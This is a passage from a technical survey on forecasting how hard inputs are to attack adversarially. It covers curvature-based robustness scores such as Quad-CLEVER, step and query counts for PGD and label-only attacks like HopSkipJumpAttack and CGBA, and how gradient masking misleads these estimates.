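Positive curvature can at most double the estimate, because the denominator never falls below b, but negative curvature can shrink it almost to zero. At κ = 3, the modelled margin drops to 0.33 at a distance of 0.67 and then rises, so under this model an attacker moving in a straight line never crosses the boundary.

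Xu and colleagues do not say how they treat inputs without a real root, and the choice affects the ranking. Replacing the negative number under the square root with zero gives an estimate of 1.00, the same as for κ = 2. Using the first-order estimate instead gives 0.50, which would make this input look easier to attack than one with κ = 1, although its margin flattens faster. An infinite score would rank all such inputs as equally hard and harder than the rest, but a real attack might break any of them quickly because it recomputes the gradient after every step and can change direction.

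Even a perfect quadratic model locates the boundary along only one line. The boundary may be closer in another direction, so a perfect model gives an upper bound on the boundary distance, whereas CLEVER estimates a lower bound. Xu and colleagues use the score for ranking and don't offer it as a guarantee.

The formula above is for ℓ2 attacks, the kind they tested. For an ℓ∞ attack, u would move every pixel by the same amount against the sign of its gradient, and b would be the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. In a detector, each person has a separate margin. Xu and colleagues compute a score for every detected person and use the lowest as the image's score, because their attack succeeds if the detector misses even one person.

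### Second-order CLEVER

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, had already used curvature to look for a better lower bound. Instead of the curvature in one direction at the clean input, they take a worst case. Let a be the largest curvature, in absolute value, in any direction at any point in a ball of radius R around x. The margin at a distance r within the ball is then at least g − br − ar²/2, so no adversarial example can be closer than

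(−b + √(b² + 2ag)) / a,

or R if that is smaller. The expression equals 2g / (b + √(b² + 2ag)), which is the Quad-CLEVER formula with κ replaced by −a. It always has a root, since a can't be negative. It also can't exceed Quad-CLEVER for the same margin, because −a is never larger than κ.

The value of a is much harder to compute than κ. At each sampled point, Weng and colleagues use power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian and rescales it until it converges to the direction with the most curvature. They then fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima, as in the original CLEVER. Their experiment sampled 20,000 points for each image and target class, in 100 batches of 200.

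They tested the score on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with tanh, a smooth activation function. The second-order score was larger than the first-order score for 82% of images when the target was the runner-up class, but for only 46% when it was the least likely class and 24% when it was a random class. With random targets, the average fell from 0.049 for the first-order score to 0.036 for the second-order score, further below the Carlini-Wagner attack's average of 0.264.

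For individual images, the larger of the two scores was on average 44% to 77% above the smaller one, depending on the target and on which score was larger. Differences of that size could easily change how the images rank. Weng and colleagues note that the average scores usually stay close, which they take as a sign that the two methods agree. But they don't report how well either score ranks images, so we can't tell from the experiment which would better predict how hard an image is to attack.

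Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, derive a condition that helps explain the mixed results. If L is the steepest slope nearby, as in the original CLEVER, the second-order bound is at least as large as the first-order one when

a ≤ 2L(L − b) / g.

With b = 2, L = 3 and g = 1, the second-order bound is the larger of the two as long as curvature is below 6. Reducing the margin g to 0.1 raises that limit to 60. The second-order bound does better at small margins because curvature has less distance over which to change the slope. The runner-up class has the smallest margin, which fits the 82%. But the least likely class has the largest margin and still did better than a random class, so differences in slope and curvature between targets must also matter.

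Entesari and colleagues use the same formula to bound the distance from above. If a is a proven limit on the curvature everywhere, the margin must fall at least as fast along u as g − br + ar²/2. The boundary distance therefore lies between

2g / (b + √(b² + 2ag)) and 2g / (b + √(b² − 2ag)).

With g = 1, b = 2 and a = 1, the lower and upper bounds are 0.45 and 0.59. Quad-CLEVER's estimate lies between the same bounds as the true distance, because κ is between −a and a. If the intervals for two inputs don't overlap, Quad-CLEVER always ranks them correctly by distance. The upper bound exists only if a is at most b²/(2g), which is 2 in this example. Entesari and colleagues leave out any rival class that doesn't meet this condition, and if no class meets it, they have no upper bound.

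Proven limits on curvature are often too loose for this, especially in deep networks. In *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Singla and Feizi (2020) used such limits to search for the nearest boundary point and verify that it was the nearest. They succeeded on 44% of handwritten-digit images with a two-layer network but only 20% with a four-layer one. For a large detector, Quad-CLEVER's ranking has to be tested by experiment.

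### Computing the curvature without the Hessian

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so its Hessian has about 23 billion entries. Quad-CLEVER avoids computing it because κ requires only the product Hu, known as a Hessian-vector product. If the input moves a tiny distance h along u, the gradient changes by about h times Hu. The product is therefore the rate at which the gradient changes in that direction, and software can compute it as follows:

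1. Compute the gradient of the margin by backpropagation.
2. Divide it by −b to get u, and hold u fixed from here on.
3. Differentiate the gradient computation in the direction u, which gives Hu.
4. Multiply Hu by u entry by entry and add up the results, which gives κ.

For step 3, *Rod Flow* (2026) recommends forward-mode differentiation, which computes the derivative in one direction alongside each intermediate value. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) lists this method and others, including a second round of backpropagation. Using forward mode for both derivatives would be a poor choice because it requires a separate pass for every input value.

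According to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), a Hessian-vector product takes about 12 times as much computation as evaluating the function once, however many inputs the function has. The main drawback is memory use, because the computer must store the intermediate values from the forward pass. For a single object, Quad-CLEVER should therefore take about as much computation as a few steps of PGD, which is negligible compared with an attack of several hundred steps. CLEVER, by comparison, needs tens of thousands of gradients.

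Quad-CLEVER does not use the component of Hu at right angles to u, which measures how quickly the gradient changes direction along the path. If this component is large, the attack is likely to turn away from the straight line on which the forecast depends.

### Networks whose logits have no curvature

Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Its second derivative is therefore zero everywhere except at the kink where the input is zero. Singla and Feizi write the Hessian of a network's logits (its raw output scores) as a sum with one term for each hidden layer. Every term contains the second derivative of the activation function, so with ReLU every term is zero away from the kink.

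*Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) explains that a ReLU network's logits are linear in a small region around almost any input. If the margin is a difference between two logits, the curvature κ is therefore zero, and Quad-CLEVER gives the same result as the first-order estimate. The network isn't linear over longer distances, because its slope jumps at each kink the attacker crosses, but the second derivative at the clean input isn't affected by kinks further away.

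Suppose the margin starts at 1 and falls with a slope of 1 up to a distance of 0.4, and with a slope of 0.8 after that. It reaches zero at 1.15, but Quad-CLEVER gives 1. One remedy is to estimate the curvature by comparing the gradients at two points a distance h apart and dividing the change in slope by h. With h = 1, the curvature is 0.2 and the estimate is 1.13, which is much closer to 1.15. With h = 0.5, the curvature is 0.4 and the estimate is 1.38, which is worse than no correction. The user has to choose h without knowing where the slope changes.

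The exact second derivative can be useful in two cases, when the activation function is smooth or when the output function is curved. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) gives GELU and Swish as examples of activation functions whose second derivative doesn't vanish. Xu and colleagues do not name the activation function in their detector, YOLOv8s, but the standard release of YOLOv8 uses Swish under the name SiLU. An example of a curved output function is the one that converts logits into probabilities. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) shows that in a ReLU network, all the curvature of the standard training loss with respect to the input comes from this conversion.

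ReLU may also explain why curvature made little difference in an experiment in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026). They deliberately mislabelled 1% of a network's training images, then tested how easily an attack could make the network predict the original labels. To choose images likely to be close to the boundary, they used either a linear or a quadratic model to estimate the lowest margin an attacker could reach within an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

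With standard adversarial training, the attack restored the label for 91% of the images chosen with the linear model and 85% of those chosen with the quadratic one, counting only images whose false label the network had learned. With TRADES, another training method, the figures were 64% and 66%. But the network was a ResNet-18, which normally uses ReLU, and the margin was a difference between logits. Unless Jung and Szyller changed the activation function, which they do not mention doing, the two models should have ranked the images identically. The differences would then come from something other than curvature, such as variation between training runs.

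### When the margin is a log-confidence

The margin that Xu and colleagues use, log-confidence minus log-threshold, is curved even if the underlying logit is linear. Quad-CLEVER may therefore be correcting a distortion that the logarithm and the confidence function introduce.

As a constructed example, suppose a detector computes its confidence s from the logit z as s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) and discards anything below 0.25. Suppose also that the logit falls linearly by 1 for each unit of distance. The confidence reaches 0.25 when the logit is −1.10, so a person with a logit of 4 is 5.10 from the boundary. At the clean input, the margin log(s / 0.25) is 1.37, but it falls by only 0.018 per unit of distance because the sigmoid is nearly flat there. The first-order estimate is therefore 76. Including the directional curvature of −0.0177 gives a quadratic estimate of 11.5.

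As with the probability margin, the error grows with confidence:

| Logit | Confidence | True distance | First-order estimate | Quadratic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 3.10 | 10.6 | 3.89 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 5.10 | 76.1 | 11.5 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 7.10 | 560 | 32.5 |

All three columns of distances put these inputs in the same order because the logit has the same slope in every row. When slopes differ, the estimates can put inputs in the wrong order. For example, if a second person has a logit of 2 that falls by only 0.25 per unit of distance, their true distance is 12.4, more than twice that of the person with a logit of 4. The first-order estimates reverse this order, with 42 for the second person and 76 for the first, while the quadratic estimates of 15.6 and 11.5 preserve it. But if the second person's logit falls by 0.5 per unit, their true distance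 is 6.2, still the larger of the two, while their quadratic estimate is 7.8, below the first person's 11.5, so the quadratic order is wrong too.

The simpler solution is again to use raw scores, here the logit minus the logit of the threshold. This margin is zero at the same inputs, and in this example its first-order estimate is exact for every person, so it needs no second derivative. Weng and colleagues say that they always compute CLEVER from logits, which avoids the flat parts of the sigmoid. Xu and colleagues present their margin as following CLEVER, but it does not use logits.

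When the logit is locally linear, the Hessian-vector product adds no information that the confidence and the gradient don't already provide. The chain rule gives

κ = −b²s / (1 − s),

so Quad-CLEVER is the first-order estimate multiplied by a factor that depends only on the confidence and the threshold. With a smooth activation function, κ also has a second part, which comes from the curvature of the logit itself. Xu and colleagues do not separate the two parts or compare Quad-CLEVER with a first-order estimate on the logit. Its close match with PGD's step counts therefore isn't yet evidence that the network's own curvature improves the forecast.

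### How the boundary itself bends

The directional curvature κ describes how the margin's slope changes on the way to the boundary, not the shape of the boundary. In the log-confidence example, κ is negative, but the boundary is flat because the logit is linear.

A boundary can also be sharply curved when κ is zero. Take an input at (0, 0) with the margin g = 1 − 2x₁ − 4x₂². At the input, the margin falls fastest along x₁ and is linear in that direction, so Quad-CLEVER gives 0.5 and correctly predicts a crossing at (0.5, 0). But the boundary bends back towards the input on both sides, and its nearest points are only 0.43 away. Its radius of curvature at (0.5, 0) is 0.25. If the boundary bends towards the input at some point, and its radius of curvature there is smaller than the point's distance from the input, that point can't be the nearest one.

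The boundary's curvature at a point, in a direction v of length 1 along the boundary, is −vᵀHv / ‖∇g‖₂, with both derivatives taken at that point. It is positive where the boundary bends around the input and negative where it bends away. In the example it is 8/2 = 4, which is 1 divided by the radius. For an image with 3,072 numbers, there are 3,071 independent directions along the boundary, and the curvature can be different in each.

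In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured these curvatures on CIFAR-10 in two kinds of residual network, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70, each with and without adversarial training. For each of 100 test images, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one at right angles to the first direction, and so on for 50 directions. They measured ResNet-50's curvature on 50 of the images, using ten directions for each and the smooth activation function ELU.

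At every boundary point, some curvatures were positive and others negative, so the boundary is shaped like a saddle. It curved more in the directions the search had found than in random ones. This agrees with the cross-sections in the review by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, where the same boundary looks strongly curved or almost flat depending on the plane. A single number for a boundary's curvature can therefore be misleading, and an average close to zero doesn't mean the boundary is flat.

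The boundary was close to the images in many directions at once. For the network without adversarial training, a change of ℓ2 length 0.25 crossed it in the first direction for 98% of the images and in the tenth for 89%. This helps a straight-line forecast, since an attacker who starts in a slightly wrong direction may still meet the boundary at a similar distance.

Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and made it flatter. The training method had a much stronger effect than the architecture, although the evidence on architecture is limited. Paiton and colleagues measured WideResNet-70's curvature on only ten images, with eight directions each, and both networks belong to the same family. They trained one network of each kind on CIFAR-10, after finding little variation between training runs on handwritten digits.

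Paiton and colleagues also argue that earlier formulas for boundary curvature are wrong, including one from 2016 that differs from the formula above only in sign. They tested it on spheres, where every curvature should be 1 divided by the radius, and report an average error of 0.1 on a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions. But the 2016 method returns ten numbers, while the surface has only nine curvatures. Nine of the numbers are correct, and the tenth is a zero for the direction that leaves the surface, which accounts for the whole error. The formula is safe to use as long as v runs along the boundary.

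Someone who fits a forecast to one network should therefore check it again after adversarial training, even if the architecture stays the same. Paiton and colleagues did not measure how many steps an attack takes, so their results don't show whether a flatter boundary makes that number easier to predict. The boundary's shape more directly affects attackers who see only labels, because they estimate the boundary's direction from points on either side of it.

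## From distance to the number of steps or queries

Predicting the number of steps or queries an attack needs from the boundary distance requires knowing how far the attack moves at each step and how much of that movement lowers the margin. For an attacker with access to gradients, both depend on the rule that turns a gradient into a step. An attacker who sees only labels uses most queries to work out which way to move, so the number of queries also depends on properties of the model other than boundary distance.

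### Three step rules

Suppose that the margin is linear, with a value of g at the clean input and a gradient of ℓ2 norm b. An attack with step size α can use the gradient in three common ways. It can rescale the gradient to length 1, multiply the raw gradient by α, or move every pixel by α against the sign of its slope. The number of steps is the margin divided by the amount each step removes:

| Step rule | Size of a step | Margin removed per step | Steps needed |
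|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised ℓ2 | α | αb | g / (αb) |
| Raw gradient | αb | αb² | g / (αb²) |
| Sign | α for every pixel | α‖∇g‖₁ | g / (α‖∇g‖₁) |

For normalised gradient steps of size α, the estimated number of steps is the first-order ℓ2 distance divided by α. For sign steps, it is the first-order ℓ∞ distance divided by α. For raw gradient steps, it is the ℓ2 distance divided by αb, where b is the ℓ2 norm of the margin's gradient, because a steeper margin also makes each step longer. All three estimates are rounded up to a whole number of steps.

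Changing only the step rule can reverse which of two inputs is harder to attack. Suppose α is 0.01, input A has g = 1 and b = 1, and input B has g = 3 and b = 2. With normalised steps, A takes 100 steps and B takes 150, in line with their distances of 1 and 1.5. With raw gradient steps, A still takes 100 but B takes only 75. Sign steps can widen the gap further. If both inputs have 3,072 numbers, and A's gradient is nonzero for one of them while B's is equal in magnitude for all of them, A takes 100 sign steps and B takes 3.

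PGD takes sign steps under an ℓ∞ limit, but under an ℓ2 limit the attacker must choose between the first two rules. Xu and colleagues do not say whether they normalise the gradient. If they do, an image that breaks after 100 of their steps of 0.005 is at most 0.5 from the boundary, and a distance such as Quad-CLEVER is the right predictor of the step count. If they don't, the forecast should also account for the size of the gradient.

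Raw steps are also harder to predict on a curved margin. In the earlier detector example, a person with a logit of 4 was 5.10 from the boundary, which takes 510 normalised steps of 0.01. If the attack instead multiplies the raw gradient of the log-confidence by 0.01, its first step covers only 0.00018, because the log-confidence is almost flat there. The steps lengthen as the confidence falls, so the attack needs about 5,900 of them, far fewer than the roughly 423,000 given by the linear formula g/(αb²).

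### What the formulas assume

Besides a linear margin, the formulas assume a nearly straight path, a fixed step size, and an attack loss that moves the input in the direction that lowers the margin. They also assume that the attack uses no restarts or momentum and doesn't reach its perturbation limit.

If the steps are small, the quadratic model behind Quad-CLEVER, g − br + κr²/2, also describes a curved attack path of length r to second order, provided the attack follows the margin's gradient. Such an attack lowers the margin by the current gradient norm for each unit of path, whichever way the path points. At the clean input, this norm changes at the rate −κ along the path, just as the slope does along a straight line. Turning has no effect until the third-order term, where it makes the margin fall faster.

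For the earlier margin g = 1 − 2x₁ − 4x₂², with a starting point of (0, 0.05) and normalised steps of 0.01, the first-order estimate predicts 49 steps to the boundary and Quad-CLEVER predicts 47. An attack that follows the gradient crosses the boundary after about 44 steps, because its path bends towards points where the margin falls faster.

*Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) gives two conditions that limit how wrong the conversion can be. If the gradient norm is at least β wherever the model is correct, an attacker who follows the gradient continuously reaches the boundary within a path length of g/β, however much the path turns. The second condition, for a straight path, is that the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. The path then reaches the boundary if the first-order estimate is at most b/(2L), and its length is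 at most twice that estimate.

Larger steps can make the path zigzag. If successive steps point 60 degrees to either side of the forward direction, only half of each step's length counts as progress, so the attack takes twice as many steps as a straight path would. The attack can also get stuck before the boundary if the gradient shrinks almost to zero, or because of gradient masking.

The second assumption concerns the loss. If the attack steps at an angle θ to the margin's direction of steepest descent, a normalised step lowers the margin by αb cos θ, and the number of steps becomes g/(αb cos θ). With two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss depends only on the difference between the logits, so θ is zero. With more classes, its gradient points partly towards every rival class, in proportion to that class's probability. If two rivals are equally likely and the directions towards them are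 at right angles with equal slopes, the attack moves halfway between the two directions and takes 41% more steps than if it had aimed at either one. Xu and colleagues give a similar reason for their weaker forecast of TOG, an attack on detectors that uses a loss involving many candidate boxes at once.

The step size may shrink during the run. If each step is 1% shorter than the last, starting at 0.01, a distance of 0.5 takes 69 steps and a distance of 0.9 takes 230, compared with 50 and 90 at a fixed step size. The order is the same, but the second input now looks more than three times as hard as the first. DeepFool sets the length of each step from its own estimate of the distance, so near and far inputs may both take two or three iterations. Very large fixed steps also hide differences, since with steps of 0.1, inputs at distances of 0.02 and 0.09 both need one step.

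Attacks often reach their perturbation limit early. With the common settings for small images, a limit of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a pixel that keeps moving the same way reaches the limit after four steps, so the formula covers less than half of a ten-step attack. After that, the attack can only rearrange the perturbation within the allowed region, as it did for input u in the first section. With the settings of Xu and colleagues, normalised steps of 0.005 and an ℓ2 limit of 2.0, even an attack that moves in a straight line needs 400 of its 500 steps to reach the limit.

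Momentum adds part of the previous step to each new one. When that part is 90%, a common choice, a distance of 1 takes 18 steps instead of 100, and a distance of 0.1 takes 5 instead of 10. Restarts make the count jump. An attack that fails for 50 steps and then succeeds on the tenth step from a new random starting point has taken 60 steps, but with a different first starting point it might have taken only 10.

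On a linear margin, momentum and a step size that shrinks on a fixed schedule change the number of steps but not the ranking of the inputs. The other failures can change the ranking because they can affect some inputs more than others.

### Finding a direction from labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels learns nothing from small changes to the clean image, because they all leave the label unchanged. The attacker therefore starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and brings it closer to the original. *HopSkipJumpAttack*, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), works roughly like this for the ℓ2 norm:

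1. Add noise to the original image until the model gets it wrong.
2. Search the line between the noisy image and the original for a point on the decision boundary, halving the interval with each query.
3. Add many small random vectors, called probes, to the boundary point and query the label for each.
4. Average the probes, reversing those that leave the label correct. The result estimates the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to the boundary.
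5. Step along this estimate into the misclassified region, then return to step 2.

The attack succeeds when the total change is within the perturbation limit. Averaging works because the probes' movements along the boundary are in random directions and tend to cancel out, while their movements across it all point the same way after the reversals and add up.

The cancelling takes many queries when the input has many dimensions. Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *GeoDA*, bound the error in the average of N probes by a quantity that shrinks as 1/√N and grows roughly as √d, where d is the number of dimensions. For Gaussian probes at a flat boundary, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true normals is approximately

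0.80 / √(0.64 + d/N).

For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, the estimate is about 82 degrees off after 100 probes and 35 degrees off after 10,000. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it is still 78 degrees off after 10,000.

These probes account for nearly all the queries. HopSkipJumpAttack uses 100√t probes in iteration t, or about 4,900 over 17 iterations. Rahmati and colleagues report that it completes 17 iterations with 5,000 queries. Each iteration moves the image only once, so counting iterations would greatly understate the number of queries.

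Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020), in *SurFree*, point out that the image gets no closer to the original while the attacker is estimating the normal to the decision boundary. Their attack uses no queries for this estimate. It picks a random direction, tests a few points on an arc towards the original image, and keeps any misclassified point it finds. If it finds none, it tries another direction.

### A query count for a flat boundary

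The angle formula leads to a rough counterpart of the step counts. Let r be the boundary distance and ε the perturbation limit. If the boundary is flat, an attacker who moves from the clean image along the estimated normal crosses it at r divided by the cosine. To succeed within the limit, the cosine must be at least r/ε, which requires about

N = 1.57 · d · r² / (ε² − r²)

probes. This ignores the queries needed to locate the boundary, and a better search can reduce the number. For a CIFAR-10 image whose boundary distance is half the limit, the formula gives about 1,600 probes. At 90% of the limit it gives about 20,600, nearly thirteen times as many, although PGD with normalised steps would need only 1.8 times as many steps. Both attacks find the second image harder, but the query count rises much faster as r approaches ε.

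In Chen and colleagues' results, progress also slows near the end. On a CIFAR-10 residual network, the median ℓ2 change was 0.56 after 1,000 queries, 0.21 after 5,000 and 0.13 after 20,000. On ImageNet, with about 49 times as many dimensions, the corresponding medians were 9.75, 2.30 and 0.84, and the attack had not converged after 25,000 queries. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the number of queries needed depends on the input dimension and the smoothness of the boundary.

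Restricting the search to a subspace reduces the number of dimensions. Dohmatob and colleagues show that a random subspace with k of the d dimensions typically keeps about √(k/d) of the gradient's length. With a sixteenth of the dimensions, the boundary is about four times as far away within the subspace. In the flat model, this greater distance cancels any benefit of having fewer dimensions to probe, and it is closer to the limit. A subspace is therefore useful only if it keeps more of the gradient than a random one typically would. Rahmati and colleagues used low-frequency image patterns, which reduced the size of the change by about 27% compared with searching all dimensions.

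Some attackers also avoid estimating the normal under an ℓ∞ limit. RayS starts by moving every pixel in the same direction, then reverses the direction for a block of pixels and keeps the change if the boundary gets closer. It repeats this with smaller and smaller blocks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* that such searches can approximate the sign of the gradient, and identify the number of dimensions and accumulated sign errors as the main obstacles. If the slopes within a block have different signs, reversing the block helps at some pixels and hurts at others. The arrangement of signs across the image therefore affects the number of queries, although on a linear margin the number of sign steps PGD needs depends on the gradient only through its ℓ1 norm.

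### Flat and curved boundaries

If the boundary is curved, even a perfectly estimated normal at one boundary point doesn't point from the original image to the nearest boundary point. GeoDA therefore estimates the normal at a boundary point, searches along it from the original image for a new boundary point, and repeats the process there.

Rahmati and colleagues prove that the distances from the input to these points converge to the minimum ℓ2 distance r when r is smaller than R, the boundary's radius of curvature. Eventually, each iteration multiplies the excess over r by a constant below 1. The proof assumes that the boundary is an arc of a circle, that the attacker knows every normal exactly, and that the starting direction is close enough to the best one.

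For an arc that bends around the input, the geometry gives a constant of (r/R)², where r is the distance to the boundary and R is its radius of curvature. If r = 1, R = 2 and the first boundary point is about 29 degrees from the best direction, the successive distances are 1.064, 1.017 and 1.004, so the excess over r falls by roughly three quarters each time. In its appendix, *GeoDA* gives a smaller constant, r²(R − r) / (R²(R + r)), because its derivation combines an equation for a boundary that bends around the input with one for a boundary that bends away.

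The limit on the starting direction matters when the misclassified region is narrow. Suppose the region is a ball of radius 2 whose nearest point is 1 away, so that r is again half of R. Seen from the image, the ball extends 42 degrees to each side of the best direction. If the attacker starts from a point at the edge, the normal there points 48 degrees away on the other side of that direction, so a search along it misses the ball. The proof would limit the starting angle here to 32 degrees.

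With a limited number of queries, errors in the normals add to the effect of curvature. Early errors matter less because later iterations can correct them, so Rahmati and colleagues increase the number of probes by a constant factor at each iteration. They chose a factor of about 1.4 by testing ten images.

*CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) argues that searching along the estimated normal works well on flat boundaries, but gets worse as curvature increases and can miss a narrow misclassified region. Its attack instead searches a semicircle from the original image to the current boundary point, in a plane determined by the estimated normal. No point on the semicircle is farther from the original than the current boundary point. If the boundary is flat, the semicircle also passes through the nearest boundary point in that plane, because an angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right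 angle.

On 1,000 ImageNet images, the semicircular search consistently found closer boundary points than the straight search with the same number of probes. This is partly because the straight search relies entirely on the estimated normal, which is noisy, while the semicircular search also uses the current boundary point.

Reza and colleagues also plotted the boundary for five untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label counts, and five targeted ones, in which the model must output a particular wrong label. The boundaries were nearly flat in the untargeted cases, but strongly curved around narrow regions in the targeted ones. Ten plots are a small sample, but the results on ResNet-50 fit the same pattern. The table gives the median ℓ2 change after 1,000 and 20,000 queries, with dashes where they did not test an attack:

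| Attack | Untargeted, 1,000 | Untargeted, 20,000 | Targeted, 1,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 13.42 | 1.79 | 64.27 | 7.99 |
| GeoDA | 8.41 | 2.20 | – | – |
| SurFree | 8.44 | 0.97 | – | – |
| CGBA | 6.03 | 0.59 | 78.99 | 5.38 |
| CGBA-H | 5.78 | 0.62 | 56.01 | 4.03 |

CGBA-H is a version of CGBA for curved boundaries that begins its search closer to the known misclassified point. In the targeted attack, CGBA did worst after 1,000 queries but overtook HopSkipJumpAttack by 20,000. Reza and colleagues suggest that the boundary looks flatter from the original image once the attacker has found a closer point on it. Curvature may therefore affect the number of queries most at the start, when the attacker is far from the nearest boundary point.

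Curvature also affects the estimate of the normal itself. Chen and colleagues prove that for probes of length h, the cosine between the expected estimate and the true normal is at least

1 − 9L²h²d² / (8‖∇g‖₂²),

where ∇g is the gradient at the boundary point and L limits how quickly the gradient changes nearby. The ratio L/‖∇g‖₂ is at least as large as the boundary's curvature there. An attacker can reduce this bias with smaller probes, but must then locate the boundary more precisely, or nearly all the probes will land on the same side.

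### A lower bound on queries

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) gives a lower bound on the number of queries an attacker needs, even with unlimited computing power. The attacker knows the learning algorithm and the data distribution, but not the training set. After querying the model for labels, the attacker must commit to a plan that assigns every input a change within the limit. The plan succeeds if it causes at least half the errors that an attacker with full knowledge of the model could cause.

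Different training sets lead to different decision boundaries. Let p be the largest share of these possible models, weighted by probability, against which any single plan succeeds. An attacker who wants to succeed with probability s needs at least

log₂(s / p)

queries. The reason is that q answers of yes or no can lead to at most 2^q different plans, which together succeed against at most a share 2^q · p of the models. If no plan works against more than one model in a million, and the attacker wants a 99% chance of success, the bound is 20 queries.

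According to Głuch and Urbanke, an attacker needs more queries when the decision boundaries have higher entropy, meaning they are harder to predict for someone who doesn't know the training set. On a constructed two-dimensional task, they prove that the number of queries needed to attack a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, grows at least in proportion to the size of the training set. For a network with quadratic activations that separates two concentric spheres, they derive a lower bound proportional to the number of dimensions.

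Entropy depends on how hard the boundary is to predict, not on how curved it is, so even a strongly curved boundary has no entropy if every training set produces the same one. The bound also concerns an attack on the whole distribution, so it can't rank individual images. Głuch and Urbanke mention the number of queries needed to attack a given point as a separate question.

### What the two kinds of attack have in common

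Boundary distance affects both kinds of attack. It determines how far PGD has to travel, and how accurately an attacker who sees only labels must estimate the normal to succeed within the limit. Most of the other properties matter mainly to one of them:

| Property | Attacker with gradients | Attacker with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary distance | more steps | more queries, especially near the limit |
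| Slope and directional curvature of the margin | change the step count | no separate effect |
| Direction of the attack's loss | can lengthen the path | no effect |
| Boundary curvature | matters mainly once the attack reaches its limit | affects the normal and the search along it |
| Number of dimensions | no direct effect on normalised steps | more probes for the same accuracy |
| Entropy of the boundary | no effect, since the model is known | raises the minimum number of queries |

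The margin's slope and curvature have no separate effect on the number of queries a label-only attack makes, because the labels don't depend on them. For example, replacing the margin with its cube leaves the labels and the boundary unchanged, so the attack would make the same queries. But raw gradient steps would change in length, and the first-order estimate of the distance would fall to a third of its value.

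Quad-CLEVER can therefore predict how many queries a label-only attack needs only to the extent that it ranks images by their actual distance to the boundary. The papers on HopSkipJumpAttack, GeoDA and CGBA compare attacks mainly by the median perturbation size after a given number of queries, which doesn't show whether the images that need the most queries also need the most PGD steps.

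## When the gradient gives the wrong distance

The first-order estimate, CLEVER and Quad-CLEVER all take the slope of the margin from the model's gradients, so they can fail under gradient masking, where adversarial examples still exist but the gradients are a poor guide to them. Hitaj and colleagues found a subtle form of masking. In more severe cases the gradients are zero, and a difficulty score computed from them is unrelated to the boundary distance.

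### Goodfellow's staircase

Weng and colleagues offered CLEVER, the margin divided by an estimate of the steepest slope nearby, as a way to judge a model without relying on any attack. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that masking inflates the score just as it makes attacks fail. His counterexample puts a rounding function in front of an ordinary, undefended network:

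h(x) = ⌈cx⌉ / c

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number, and c is the number of levels between 0 and 1. With c = 255, a pixel of 0.5 becomes 128/255, or about 0.502. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The graph of h is a staircase, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jumps.
2. CLEVER computes gradients at random points, which almost surely miss the jumps. By the chain rule, every sampled gradient of the combined model is zero.
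3. The estimate of the steepest slope is therefore zero, and the margin divided by it is infinite.
4. Rounding moves each pixel by less than 1/255, so the network behind the staircase is still highly sensitive to its input.

CLEVER caps its score at its sampling radius, which was 5 in the original experiments, so every image would score 5. That is about 20 times the average distance at which an attack succeeded on the simple CIFAR-10 network discussed earlier. The first-order estimate and Quad-CLEVER would both divide by zero, so none of the three methods could rank the images. The staircase wouldn't reduce the network's accuracy, because ordinary digital photographs already use its 256 levels.

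CLEVER's theorem requires a limit on how steep the function can be, which a staircase violates at its jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a ramp that takes up a fraction δ of the step. This makes the slope finite everywhere, and a random value of one pixel lands on a ramp with probability δ. Shrinking δ can make the chance of ever sampling a nonzero gradient arbitrarily small.

With 3,072 numbers per image and 512,000 sampled points, there are about 1.6 billion chances to hit a ramp, so δ must be below about one in 160 billion to give CLEVER a 99% chance of missing them all. If the ramps are somewhat wider, a few of the sampled gradients are enormous and the score comes out close to zero. The theorem still holds, since the true steepest slope grows as 1/δ and the correct bound shrinks towards zero, but the estimate of that slope fails.

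The 32-bit numbers many networks use are too coarse to represent ramps that narrow. Goodfellow's second point is that a computer rounds every number, so any function it evaluates is either constant or changes in jumps. Strictly speaking, then, no useful model meets the theorem's condition. This usually does no harm, but a sigmoid unit can saturate until the computer rounds its gradient to zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user who gets a high score can't tell whether the model is robust or the method has failed.

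### The reply from CLEVER's developers

Weng and colleagues answered that CLEVER is a white-box tool, meant for people who know how their network processes its input. Such a user can bypass the staircase with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. BPDA runs the model forwards with the staircase in place, but treats the staircase as the identity function when computing the gradient. This works because the staircase's output, h(x), is close to x.

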